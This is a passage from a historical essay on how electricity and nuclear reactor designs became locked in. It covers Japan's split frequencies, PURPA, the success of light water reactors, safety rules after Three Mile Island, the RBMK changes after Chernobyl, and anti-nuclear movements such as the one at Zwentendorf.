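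The campaigners for city ownership influenced the outcome, since without them the companies would have had less reason to ask for regulation. But they had wanted to change the direction of the industry, and in most places they got a commission to watch over prices instead. Hirsh and Sovacool think this was a weak safeguard, because state regulators had small budgets and little press attention, and they faced well-paid utility lawyers.

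A simpler explanation for the result is that large stations were cheaper. *The central station and the isolated plant*, from the economics blog Knowledge Problem, takes this view, but allows that a private plant could still be the better choice for some large users. Insull's prices support this explanation, since they fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909, a drop few factory owners could ignore for long. But the big turbines arrived in the same years as the state commissions, so the dates don't settle which explanation is right.

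City-owned utilities became the norm in Scandinavia, Germany, the Netherlands and parts of Britain and Canada, where engineers had access to the same turbines as engineers elsewhere. Economies of scale therefore favoured large stations but did not determine who owned them. Voters and councils had a real choice about ownership, and they chose differently in different countries. They had less influence over size, since even London's small stations were eventually replaced by larger ones.

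### Japan's two frequencies

The frequency of an alternating current is the number of cycles it completes each second, measured in hertz. All the generators on a connected network must turn in step, so a 50 hertz network cannot connect directly to a 60 hertz network.

In the mid-1890s an electricity company in Tokyo bought 50 hertz generators from the German firm AEG, and one in Osaka bought 60 hertz machines from General Electric. Either frequency was suitable for lighting a city, and no power line connected the two cities. Other companies in eastern Japan adopted Tokyo's frequency, and those in the west adopted Osaka's. The country still has 50 hertz in the east and 60 in the west.

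Engineers send power across the border by converting it to direct current and then back to alternating current at the other frequency. The converters are a gateway technology, like the rotary converter, but Japan had built few of them by 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami knocked out many power stations in the east. Western Japan could send no more than 1.2 gigawatts across the border, while the Tokyo utility alone had supplied about 60 gigawatts at its peak the previous summer. Hitachi, which is supplying some of the new converters, says that limits on transfers made rolling blackouts unavoidable in parts of the Tokyo region. In the summer of 2011, the government imposed legal limits on electricity use in the east.

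According to OCCTO, the national body that coordinates Japan's grid companies, a government study group recommended in April 2012 that the capacity be raised to 2.1 gigawatts by fiscal year 2020 and then to 3 gigawatts as soon as possible. A new 0.9 gigawatt link, with 89 kilometres of overhead line, raised it to 2.1 gigawatts in 2021, where it remains today.

The remaining 0.9 gigawatts are taking longer. In September 2025, OCCTO's *進捗中の広域系統整備計画の工事費について* (2025), a report on construction costs, still gave March 2028 as the completion date. OCCTO's latest progress report gives November 2031, more than 20 years after the earthquake, and puts the cost at 183.7 billion yen (about 1.2 billion dollars).

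A project within the 60 hertz area gives some idea of how much of this is due to the frequency border. A second line between the Chubu and Kansai regions will add 3 gigawatts for about 59 billion yen, according to *Advancement of the Long-Term Transmission Expansion Plan* (Goto, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026). Per gigawatt, capacity across the frequency border costs about ten times as much. The comparison exaggerates the effect of frequency, because the Chubu–Kansai project largely uses existing infrastructure, while the border project includes new power lines as well as converters. OCCTO also reports trouble acquiring land for one of its mountain lines, which could happen at any frequency.

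The choice of frequency would have been easy to influence in 1895. A government rule, or even a letter between the two companies, might have been enough. But nobody ran a campaign like Edison's, because nobody was frightened of 50 hertz, no firm was losing contracts over it, and the people who would need power from the other half of the country in 2011 were not yet born.

The rotary converter spread quickly because every company that installed one could immediately sell cheaper power. A frequency converter between Japan's 50 Hz and 60 Hz regions, by contrast, is most valuable in an emergency. Japan's regional utilities mostly generated their own power, so they probably saw little reason to pay for more converter capacity than they normally used.

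### How a system gains momentum

Hughes's idea of technological momentum helps to explain why outsiders lost influence as the American system grew. A young electricity company needs the council to let it dig up the street, banks to lend to it, and customers to give up gas, so any of them can ask for something in return.

As the company grows, its managers try to bring these outsiders into the system. Hirsh and Sovacool describe this process in the United States. State regulation protected utilities from takeover by cities and gave them a nearly certain income, which made borrowing cheaper. Banks earned money by financing new power stations, and manufacturers by equipping them. Universities set up degrees in electrical engineering, whose graduates knew how to run the existing system. Customers were content too, because the household price of a kilowatt-hour, in 2004 prices, had fallen from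 544 cents in 1892 to about 10 cents by 1970.

Hughes describes a system at this stage as closing itself, because it has absorbed many of the forces that could once have changed it. Its managers favour *conservative* inventions, such as a bigger turbine, which improve the system without threatening their control, and resist *radical* ones, which would let others compete with it. Hughes argues that the system is also shaping society by this point. Households and factories come to depend on the network as they acquire more electrical equipment, and American electricity consumption grew by about 7 percent a year from 1920 to 1973.

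Momentum cannot explain why a system did not change if the lack of change is the only evidence of momentum. Hughes partly avoids this circularity by naming the groups that resist change and their reasons, which historians can check. He also said that chance events, disasters and changes of conviction could together divert a mature system ("a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion"). A system that changed course easily without such pressure would count against his argument.

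### The law of 1978

The American utilities did change course, but they were already in difficulty by then. Power stations had stopped becoming more efficient in the 1960s, and the largest new units, over 1,000 megawatts, kept breaking down. Then the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of fuel. Better technology had let utilities lower their prices for decades, but now they had to ask regulators for increases. Customers turned against them and used less power, and demand grew by only about 2.4 percent a year from 1973 to 2003.

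In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA), one of five energy laws President Carter had proposed. An obscure part of it encouraged small power plants, especially those that used their waste heat in a factory. It required utilities to buy these plants' electricity at the price they would otherwise have paid to generate the power or buy it elsewhere. Until then, an independent producer had usually needed the goodwill of the local monopoly, which had no reason to help a competitor.

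The small plants did better than almost anyone expected. They produced both electricity and heat from the same fuel, so they could use 50 percent or more of its energy, compared with about 40 percent at the best utility stations. The law also encouraged work on wind and solar power, and by 2002 wind power cost less than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on average.

The political effect was even larger. Utilities had justified their monopolies by saying that one large company could always generate power more cheaply than several small ones, and the independent plants showed that this was no longer true. In 1992 Congress gave independent producers wider access to the transmission lines, and by September 2001, 23 states had passed laws that let customers choose their supplier. The share of American generating capacity outside the utilities rose from 1.5 percent in 1992 to 34.7 percent in 2003, according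 to Department of Energy figures cited by Hirsh and Sovacool. Some of this increase came from existing power stations that many utilities sold to independent companies under the state laws.

This fits Hughes's account fairly well. The oil crisis was the catastrophe, and the conversion came when regulators and legislators stopped believing in natural monopoly. Chance also played a part, because Congress had not set out to end the monopolies. Hirsh and Sovacool call the effects on the monopolies the law's least intended consequences. The case shows that a legislature could change a mature system, but it doesn't show that the legislature could control the result.

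The monopolies might have ended even without PURPA. Congress had begun to open airlines to competition at about the same time, and Britain introduced competition in electricity generation in 1990 without such a law. The fading economic advantage of large stations may have mattered more than any one statute. In the United States, though, PURPA supplied the working examples that persuaded regulators, so it probably affected at least when and how the change came.

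Once the managers had lost control, other groups could make demands again. Environmental campaigners won money for renewable energy in several of the state laws, and 18 states later required suppliers to get some of their power from renewable sources. A 1999 Texas law called for 2,000 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2009, and producers had installed 1,293 by the end of 2004. But California suspended competition after shortages and a utility bankruptcy in 2000 and 2001, and several other states slowed their plans.

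The small plants that PURPA encouraged resembled the isolated plants that Insull had competed against, except that most of them connected to the grid and sold power through it. Even the trade associations for wind power and for combined heat and power said their plants would supplement the network and could not replace it. The law had changed who could generate electricity, but the new producers still had to deliver it as alternating current at 60 hertz.

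## How did one type of nuclear reactor take the market?

Nearly all the reactors that American utilities bought in the 1960s were light water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the reactor and to slow neutrons. Most of the world's reactors are now of this type. Few engineers could have predicted this in 1955, when an international conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy met in Geneva and about 100 types of reactor seemed feasible. Engineers were still seriously considering about 12 types when a second conference met in 1958.

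In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argues that light water reactors won because they were well ahead of their rivals when a civilian market appeared. The US Navy had already developed them for submarines. If Cowan is right, light water reactors may have won even though another design was better.

### Light water, heavy water and gas graphite

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, but slow neutrons do this much more readily than fast ones. Most reactors therefore contain a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons as they bounce off its atoms. They also need a *coolant*, which carries heat from the fuel to make steam for a turbine.

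A *light water* reactor uses ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs *enriched* fuel, which contains more than the natural 0.7 percent of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. In one version, the pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core liquid, and its heat boils water in a second loop. In the other, the boiling water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

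A *heavy water* reactor uses water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water, so it is expensive to produce, but it absorbs so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium. A *gas-graphite* reactor uses solid graphite as its moderator and a gas, usually carbon dioxide, as its coolant. The early ones also ran on natural uranium.

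Reactor types differ in how they respond to a loss of coolant. If a large pipe breaks in a light water reactor, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam. The chain reaction stops without the water to moderate it, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can melt unless emergency pumps bring more water in time. A gas coolant cannot boil away, and a massive graphite core warms up slowly, so operators have longer to respond. Canada's heavy water reactor sends its coolant through many separate tubes instead of one large pressure vessel, so one burst tube is less serious.

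Differences like these are part of Cowan's case for the rival designs, but those designs had their own dangers. Hot graphite can burn in air. In the Canadian design, the moderator is separate from the coolant and stays in place when the coolant is lost, so the chain reaction continues until the operators or automatic systems stop it.

### The submarine reactor

A nuclear submarine can stay hidden longer than a diesel one because a reactor doesn't need air. Hyman Rickover, the officer who led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a hull and run reliably, and the price of its electricity hardly mattered. He chose a pressurised-water reactor for the first nuclear submarine and, according to Cowan, did so before some other studies were complete.

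The navy tried both a pressurised water reactor, which Westinghouse built for the *Nautilus*, and a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which General Electric built for the *Seawolf*. The sodium reactor had persistent trouble with its superheaters, which raise the temperature of the steam, and the navy made water-cooled reactors its standard. By 1962 it had 26 nuclear submarines in operation and 30 under construction, as Di Nucci (2019) recounts in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*. General Electric's reactor failed, but the company gained experience that helped it enter the civilian market with a boiling water design.

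The submarine programme led directly to the first large American nuclear power station. In 1953 the government dropped its plan for a nuclear aircraft carrier to free money for civilian power. Rickover proposed building a power station instead, partly because the work would still be useful if the carrier project was revived. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that controlled American nuclear work, wanted more research first, but others in the government overruled it because they wanted a working station before the Soviet Union could claim the lead. The navy's type of reactor was the fastest and most dependable choice. The 60-megawatt station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in late 1957.

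Other countries' first choices also came out of wartime and military work. The United States had a near monopoly on enriched uranium in the West and would not share it. Britain and France wanted plutonium for bombs, which gas-graphite reactors could make from natural uranium. Britain's first such station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956, a year before Shippingport. Canada, which chose not to build nuclear weapons, continued with heavy water, which it had studied during the war.

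### What engineers thought electricity would cost

In cost estimates from the 1950s, no reactor type was clearly the cheapest. The table shows the estimates Cowan compares, in mills (tenths of a US cent) per kilowatt-hour.

| Estimate | Light water | Rival types |
|---|---|---|
| Industry teams, 1951–53 | 6.4 (boiling), 6.8 (pressurised) | 6.5 (fast breeder), 10.3 (sodium graphite) |
| From 1955 data | at least 14.7 | 4.7 (gas graphite) |
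| Project Size-Up, Britain | 13.1 | 8.0 (gas graphite) |
| Project Size-Up, United States | 19.6 | 17.9 (gas graphite) |

The industry teams estimated that a light water reactor would be cheapest, but by only 0.1 mills over the fast breeder, a reactor without a moderator that makes new fuel as it runs. Theodore Stern, who summarised their results in 1954, warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 mills might lie within the margin of uncertainty. The estimates from 1955 data reversed the order and put light water at three times the cost of gas graphite. Cowan notes that these figures assumed fairly small water-cooled plants, which probably made them look more expensive than necessary.

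In the Project Size-Up figures, the estimated cost of a gas-graphite station was more than twice as high in the United States as in Britain. This gap was larger than the gap between reactor types within either country. A buyer in 1957 could have made an honest case for either type.

Most of the experts who might have advised that buyer had a stake in the answer. In June 1957 the trade magazine *Nucleonics* printed a debate on whether natural or enriched uranium was the better fuel. W. B. Lewis of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state company developing heavy water reactors, argued for natural uranium, and W. E. Shoupp of Westinghouse argued for enriched uranium.

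### Subsidies and fixed prices

Western Europe was the largest market outside the United States, and in 1958 six of its countries set up a joint nuclear agency, Euratom. France had hoped Euratom would spread French gas-graphite reactors. But in 1959 Euratom and the AEC began a joint programme that supported only reactor types on which American research was well advanced. Buyers got cheap loans from the US Export-Import Bank and could pay for their enriched uranium later, and the AEC guaranteed how much energy the fuel would yield.

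The programme sold only three power stations. Di Nucci nevertheless considers it very important, because American manufacturers that took part had to license their designs to European firms or set up subsidiaries in Europe. European companies learned to build light water reactors, and American subsidies paid part of the cost. British officials complained of unfair competition. Britain sold its own gas-graphite reactor to only two foreign buyers, in Italy and Japan.

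American utilities remained cautious until late 1963, when General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt station at Oyster Creek for a fixed price. Under this kind of *turnkey* contract, the manufacturer pays for any overrun. General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent less than the cost the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. By Cowan's count, American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965.

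Both manufacturers lost heavily on these fixed-price contracts, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy. They stopped offering the contracts in mid-1966, after 13 or 14 plants. But utilities had taken the low prices as a sign that the technology was ready, and in the next year and a half they ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price.

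The United States and Europe encouraged each other's enthusiasm for light water reactors. Cowan points out that the American orders made light water look like a breakthrough to Europeans, while Europe's willingness to give up its own reactor designs reassured American utilities. Neither side had much operating experience. In 1968 the largest light water reactor that had run for a year or more produced 200 megawatts, while those on order averaged 926.

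### How a better design can lose

Cowan explains the outcome with a problem from probability theory called the *multi-armed bandit*. A gambler faces a slot machine with several arms, which pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Each pull may pay out, and it gives the gambler some information about that arm but none about the others. Cowan treats each type of reactor as an arm and each decision to build one as a pull. Unlike the arms of a slot machine, a type of reactor improves as people build more of it.

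Suppose buyers know that design A works well in 60 percent of stations. Design B works well in 70 percent, but nobody knows that. B worked in two of three earlier experiments, so a buyer estimates its success rate at 67 percent and builds a B station. The station has a 30 percent chance of not working well. If that happens, B's record falls to two out of four, or 50 percent, and the buyer switches to A. Nobody builds another B, so its record stays at 50 percent permanently.

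The buyer in this made-up example behaves sensibly at every step and still has at least a 30 percent chance of ending up with the worse design. A more patient buyer would give B extra trials, since a good result would help with every later purchase. But if future benefits count for less than present ones, even a buyer following the best strategy would abandon B after enough bad results. Meanwhile, A improves with each new station, so B would need an ever better record to get another trial. Real utilities had even less reason to experiment than the buyer in the example, because a utility that built an unfamiliar reactor took the whole risk, while other utilities could learn from the result without sharing that risk.

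The model depends on reactors improving with experience, and Cowan gives evidence that they did. At Pickering in Ontario, the time needed to start up a new reactor fell from 91 days to 12. The economist Martin Zimmerman estimated that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing a second cut it by another 4 percent. Pickering's reactors use heavy water, which supports Cowan's argument because it suggests that other types could also have improved if they had received the early orders.

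But the total cost of building American plants went up. Gillespie and colleagues report that plants completed after 1975 took, on average, more than twice as long to build as earlier ones. They suggest causes including larger and more complicated designs, new safety requirements and inexperienced buyers, about half of whom bought only one reactor. Engineers may have been learning to build more cheaply while these other factors added more to the cost than the learning saved.

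The timing of the orders is a bigger problem for the model. Cowan's gambler sees the result of each pull before choosing the next. American utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants were running, so most of them cannot have been responding to those plants' results. They were relying on manufacturers' promises and on one another's orders. A head start can still decide a market this way, which is perhaps more worrying because buyers have less chance to discover that a design is bad.

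### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan concedes that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had won the market. Showing that gas graphite meets this definition would require knowing how it would have performed after decades of the same funding and attention that light water received.

Gillespie and colleagues give the strongest evidence for the opposing view, that light water reactors won on merit. They conclude that light water proved the most economical and reliable of the many reactor types the AEC tested, first in experiments and then in a demonstration programme with utilities. The demonstrations included a sodium-graphite reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, and a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, that used an organic liquid. The Fermi fast breeder near Detroit, finished in 1963, never entered commercial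 operation because of continuing safety and technical problems. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* likewise describes the demonstrations as eliminating options that were too difficult, less safe or uneconomic.

These were fair tests of particular plants, but less clearly of the reactor types. Light water reactors had already had years of naval development, while most rival types had only one demonstration plant each, which made their failures harder to interpret. Pathfinder, a boiling water reactor in South Dakota, never entered commercial operation either, because its extra system for superheating steam inside the reactor caused so much trouble. Simpler boiling water reactors were already working elsewhere, so engineers could blame the superheater rather than the reactor type. They had no such comparison when the only plant of a type failed.

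Even an early failure is good evidence against a design when engineers understand its cause. Breakthrough Journal's *Five Pro-Nuclear But Myths* lists sodium leaks and fires, corrosion, and metal made brittle by neutrons. Some of these problems come from the materials themselves, and more reactor orders would not have made sodium safe to expose to air. This argument weakens the case for sodium-cooled reactors much more than the case for gas-graphite or heavy-water reactors. The American demonstration programme never included a British-style gas-graphite station.

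Countries that backed those types had mixed results. Heavy water did well in Canada. Using records up to 1987, Cowan compared *load factors*, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant actually produces, and found that they were higher for heavy water than for light water. The gap shrank when Cowan averaged by country, because Belgium and Sweden ran their light water plants extremely well. Heavy water's lead also didn't last. American light water plants raised their average load factor from under 60 percent in the late 1980s to about 90 percent in the early 2000s, while Ontario's utility decided in 1997 to take seven of its heavy water reactors out of service. Good management seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of reactor.

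Gas graphite reactors did worse. In the mid-1960s Britain chose an improved version, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, over an American boiling water design. Construction ran into long delays, and Di Nucci calls the result a "technological and commercial disaster". Yet Cowan found that, since the mid-1980s, these reactors had looked more reliable than other types once they were running. Britain's trouble may have come partly from awarding the first five stations to five different industrial groups. Their designs differed enough for each to count as a prototype, which left little opportunity to learn from repetition.

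The Soviet Union offers a test of whether light water reactors needed American subsidies. In *Advanced Technology and Public Policy* (1979), the political scientist Peter deLeon compares six national programmes and finds that Soviet engineers demonstrated four reactor types before settling on two: a graphite reactor cooled by water and a pressurised water reactor. The pressurised water reactor was apparently cheaper to build and more efficient. Soviet engineers chose it without Euratom or General Electric's prices, which suggests that the design had real advantages. But the Soviet navy also used pressurised water reactors in its submarines, so the comparison can't separate those advantages from the effects of a military head start.

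More recent judgements depend partly on what the writer values. In Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg agrees with Cowan that light water was not inherently superior, and criticises its inefficient use of fuel and the waste it produces. Gillespie and colleagues looked at cost and reliability, which mattered more to the utilities buying the reactors. There is good evidence that light water won its market before anybody could know how the reactor types compared, but much weaker evidence that the world got the wrong one. Canada's experience shows only that at least one rival could work.

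### When the choice closed

Countries settled on a reactor type at different times. The United States had largely done so by the mid-1960s. The AEC concentrated on light water after rival types failed in the second round of its demonstrations, and in 1962 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy set aside $20 million in subsidies for large light water plants. Utilities that began buying reactors in 1963 could choose between two light water designs, pressurised and boiling water, but the AEC had already narrowed their options.

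A late American rival to light water, General Atomic's large gas-cooled reactor, won orders in the early 1970s, but the utilities cancelled them when money was short. Cowan notes that three of the six utilities were planning light water stations at the same time and cancelled none of those.

In Germany the important decision came in 1961, when two utilities chose an American boiling water reactor over a British gas-graphite one for the country's first commercial-sized station. France switched away from gas-graphite reactors in 1969, after its national electricity company and its nuclear industry had lobbied publicly against them for about two years. Until then, the French atomic energy agency, which had developed the country's gas-graphite design, had kept it going with the support of President de Gaulle, who wanted independence from foreign technology. De Gaulle left office in 1969.

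Britain was the last country to switch to light water reactors, and Canada never did. Britain's electricity board asked for American pressurised water reactors in 1973, but the government chose a British heavy water design the next year. It abandoned that design and turned to pressurised water in 1977–78. Internationally, then, the choice of reactor was settled gradually between about 1961 and 1978. Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance* describes how manufacturers' newer designs at the start of this century still evolved from light water reactors.

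In the early 1950s, when choosing a type of reactor meant choosing what to develop, Rickover and the AEC had a great deal of influence over which type would be built. Ten years later the main buyers had more. Germany's utilities bought the reactor they preferred, and France's national utility eventually prevailed over the agency that had developed the French design. Britain's utility wanted to make the same change, but the government could refuse.

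Congress had leverage over the reactor companies but did not use it to influence the choice of reactor. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, General Electric and Westinghouse said they would not sell commercial reactors without protection from the cost of a major accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which limited the owners' liability. It could have asked for more in return, such as further trials of other reactor types before large orders began. The companies might have agreed, since they had little prospect of a market without the law.

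Keeping several types under development also seems to have helped. *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies* (DeLeon, 1976) found that the most successful countries had typically done so. *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (Allen, 1976) likewise advised against putting all the effort into one project. The United States developed several types while it was experimenting, but once utilities started buying reactors, it had no comparable way to keep the alternatives in development.

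### Why the public had no part in it

Ordinary citizens played almost no part in this history until after the design had been chosen. Secrecy is the most obvious reason. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information about nuclear technology in the United States was "born secret", meaning it was classified unless the government decided otherwise. A 1954 law gave private companies access to restricted data to build reactors, but it did little to help anyone else compare designs. Even state policymakers and university researchers outside the national laboratories played no substantial part, according to Gillespie and colleagues.

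*Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, in The New Atlantis, blames technocrats who pushed the public aside and declared a dangerous reactor design safe. The AEC's dual role supports part of this charge, since until 1974 it both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. But military secrecy and the regulator's conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation, because state agencies, manufacturers and utilities also chose the reactors in Canada and West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons programmes.

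A simpler reason is that few people had reason to care which type of reactor was built. A cyclist could feel the difference between two bicycles, but electricity is the same whichever type of reactor produces it. Residents near a proposed site had the strongest reason to ask questions, but most sites were not proposed until utilities had placed their orders. American utilities bought all their commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975, mostly before large plants had run long enough for their faults to become widely known.

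An earlier public debate probably would not have produced a different reactor either. People who later protested against nuclear power mostly objected to radiation, accidents and waste, which every type of reactor involves. Lindberg sees little sign that accidents have pushed governments or utilities towards other types, and expects that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would end nuclear power rather than lead to a replacement. But an earlier debate might have slowed orders, leaving more time to compare the designs.

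When local people did get involved, they could stop a plant. The AEC had agreed to support a large station for Los Angeles at Corral Canyon, provided the city found a suitable site. Public opposition kept the city from using the canyon, and the contract ended in 1970. By then American utilities had ordered dozens of other light water reactors.

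## What can still be changed after a design has won, and at what price?

By 1970, American campaigners could persuade almost nobody to adopt another type of reactor, but they could still change the reactors that utilities were buying. Over the next fifteen years they won changes, mostly safeguards, through the courts, a long public hearing and the response to an accident.

### Courts, hearings and Three Mile Island

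In 1971 opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, persuaded a federal appeals court that the AEC itself had to weigh the environmental effects of each plant. The AEC stopped issuing licences for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures. But judges would not go much further. Kitschelt (1986) notes in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a licence to build or run a nuclear plant.

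The argument over emergency cooling, which floods the core if a pipe breaks, dealt more with the engineering. In 1970 and 1971, engineers at a federal laboratory in Idaho tested such a system on a small, electrically heated model, and most of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The AEC issued interim rules. In January 1972 it opened hearings on them, which lasted until mid-1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages.

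The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford to question witnesses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Several engineers from the AEC's own laboratories admitted that they doubted the calculations behind the rules. The final rules lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Manufacturers divided the fuel into more, thinner rods, which run cooler. The Union of Concerned Scientists had called for a halt to new licences but got stricter safety rules instead.

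On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's safety work in 1975, then required better instruments, more training and evacuation plans for the surrounding area. Gillespie and colleagues point out that new rules applied to finished plants as well as those under construction. Utilities therefore had to retrofit reactors the government had already approved.

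### What the safeguards cost

American nuclear plants were getting more expensive for several reasons at once, and Gillespie and colleagues could not separate them. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues made some progress in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) by closely studying the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost (materials and labour) more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

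Their model calculates this cost from the amounts of steel and concrete, prices, wages and how quickly workers install each material. The researchers worked out how much each of these added to the increase, then used patents, journal articles and a survey of workers to assign the changes to causes. Safety inspections and procedures that slowed work on the site account for about 30 percent of the increase, and research and design account for roughly another 30 percent. The remaining 40 percent or so comes from other problems on site, such as missing tools and low morale.

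The 30 percent probably understates total spending on safety, because some of the design work was also for safety. For example, Westinghouse's newer reactor, the AP1000, relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling. To let the air through, engineers separated the steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to support itself, and the steel became five times as thick. But the estimate also depends on how much of each slowdown the researchers blamed on safety procedures, and other engineers might divide it differently.

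The figure also does not apply to whole plants. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 percent of the increase in a whole plant's cost between those years came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. According to a government database of the period, indirect costs rose partly because new safety rules kept changing the design during construction, but Eash-Gates and colleagues did not measure that part separately.

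The timing of a safeguard probably matters as much as its content. A rule introduced before construction starts adds steel and concrete, but one introduced halfway through also adds redesign, repeated work and months of interest on the loan. Interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of nuclear plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35 percent a decade earlier, although high interest rates caused part of the increase. Going without safeguards was also expensive. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took until 1993 and cost about a billion dollars.

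### The Soviet reactor that changed only after Chernobyl

Soviet engineers did not fix serious faults in the RBMK, their water-cooled graphite reactor, until it caused a catastrophe. The water absorbs some neutrons, so if it boils away, more remain to split atoms and the reaction speeds up, whereas in a light water reactor the loss of water stops the reaction.

The control rods were also flawed. They had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons, so lowering a fully raised rod could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core. Engineers saw this effect in 1983 while starting a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers knew about it but had not corrected it by 26 April 1986, when operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button and the power surged. No outsider in the Soviet Union could have questioned the designers as Kendall and Ford questioned the AEC's engineers.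 A public hearing might have revealed the Ignalina result, though we cannot know whether anyone would have acted on it in time.

After the accident, engineers altered the RBMKs that were still running. They placed about 80 extra neutron absorbers in each core and raised the fuel's enrichment from 2 to 2.4 percent to compensate. They also redesigned the rods and cut the time for a full shutdown from 18 seconds to 12. Together the changes reduced the effect of boiling on the reaction by more than four-fifths.

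The changes could not make boiling slow the reaction, because the graphite had to stay. The reactors also lacked a full containment building, and adding one around such a large machine was impractical. The European Union made closing Ignalina a condition of Lithuania's membership, and the second reactor there shut at the end of 2009. Russia faced no such condition and was still running seven RBMKs in 2025.

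### The finished plant at Zwentendorf

Austria stopped its only nuclear power station from opening after it had been built. The plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube near Vienna, was to be the first of six, according to the environmental scientist Meadows (1987). Protests grew from the mid-1970s. The House of Austrian History's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* lists left-wing groups and an alliance led by a geology professor, Alexander Tollmann, among the organisers. The government, the trade unions and industry all wanted the plant to open.

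*Before the Referendum*, a history on the plant's own website, describes how the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum because he expected to win it. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 percent of voters voted no. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* gives 1,606,308 votes against, which implies a margin of about 30,000. Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the reactor. The result shows that a veto was possible, but it was too close to treat as the inevitable outcome of a strong movement.

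Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The owners hoped for a reversal and kept the plant ready to run, with 200 employees, until 1985. Meadows puts the construction cost at 8 billion schillings. The total, including upkeep and winding up the company, reached 14 billion, or about 1.02 billion euros, according to *After the Referendum*, on the same website.

### Why similar movements had different results

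Opponents of nuclear power in Sweden, the United States, France and West Germany had similar aims and often used similar tactics, but their governments responded very differently. Kitschelt attributed the differences to political institutions. One factor was how easily a new demand could reach decision-makers, which depends on such things as the number of parties and the independence of the legislature. Another was how well a government could carry out its decisions. Decentralised administration, independent courts and weak government control over the economy all make that harder.

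Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*, sets out the results Kitschelt expected from each combination:

| Country | Access for new demands | Government's ability to carry out policy | Expected tactics | Expected change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Official channels | Much |
| United States | Open | Weak | Official channels | Little |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Little |
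| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation | Little |

The scheme explains why widespread protest in France achieved so little. Opponents had few ways to influence the decision, and the state could build its plants despite them. Kitschelt also found that the student movements of the late 1960s had been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States, which supports his view that the pattern came from national institutions rather than from anything peculiar to nuclear power.

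Honda reports that critics found the scheme too static, because institutions that hardly change cannot explain why a movement grows or changes its methods. The scheme also seems to predict tactics better than results. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb tested its predictions about results in 18 countries, measuring success by the share of planned or existing reactors that each country gave up before the Chernobyl accident. On that measure, the movements in the United States and West Germany were relatively successful, and Sweden's had only limited success.

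The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Kitschelt studied official policy, and a government can keep a policy of expansion for years while lawsuits and local objections hold up its power stations. They also classify institutions differently. Kolb counts federalism and strong courts as signs of openness, which puts West Germany among the most open countries, while Kitschelt treats decentralised administration and independent courts as signs that the government has trouble carrying out its plans. Both researchers agree that German opponents gained from divided authority. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* likewise describes them using the courts and the federal system to delay plants.

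Across all 18 countries, Kolb found no significant link between a movement's strength and its success. Conflict among political leaders was most strongly linked to success. Movements also did better when trying to prevent a first nuclear plant, as in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway. Kolb attributes this to governments there having spent little and having less reason to defend the programme. Eighteen countries are too few to separate these factors, since the four without nuclear power were also small and had strong public opposition. Some of the cancelled reactors, especially in the United States, might have been cancelled anyway as demand slowed and costs rose.

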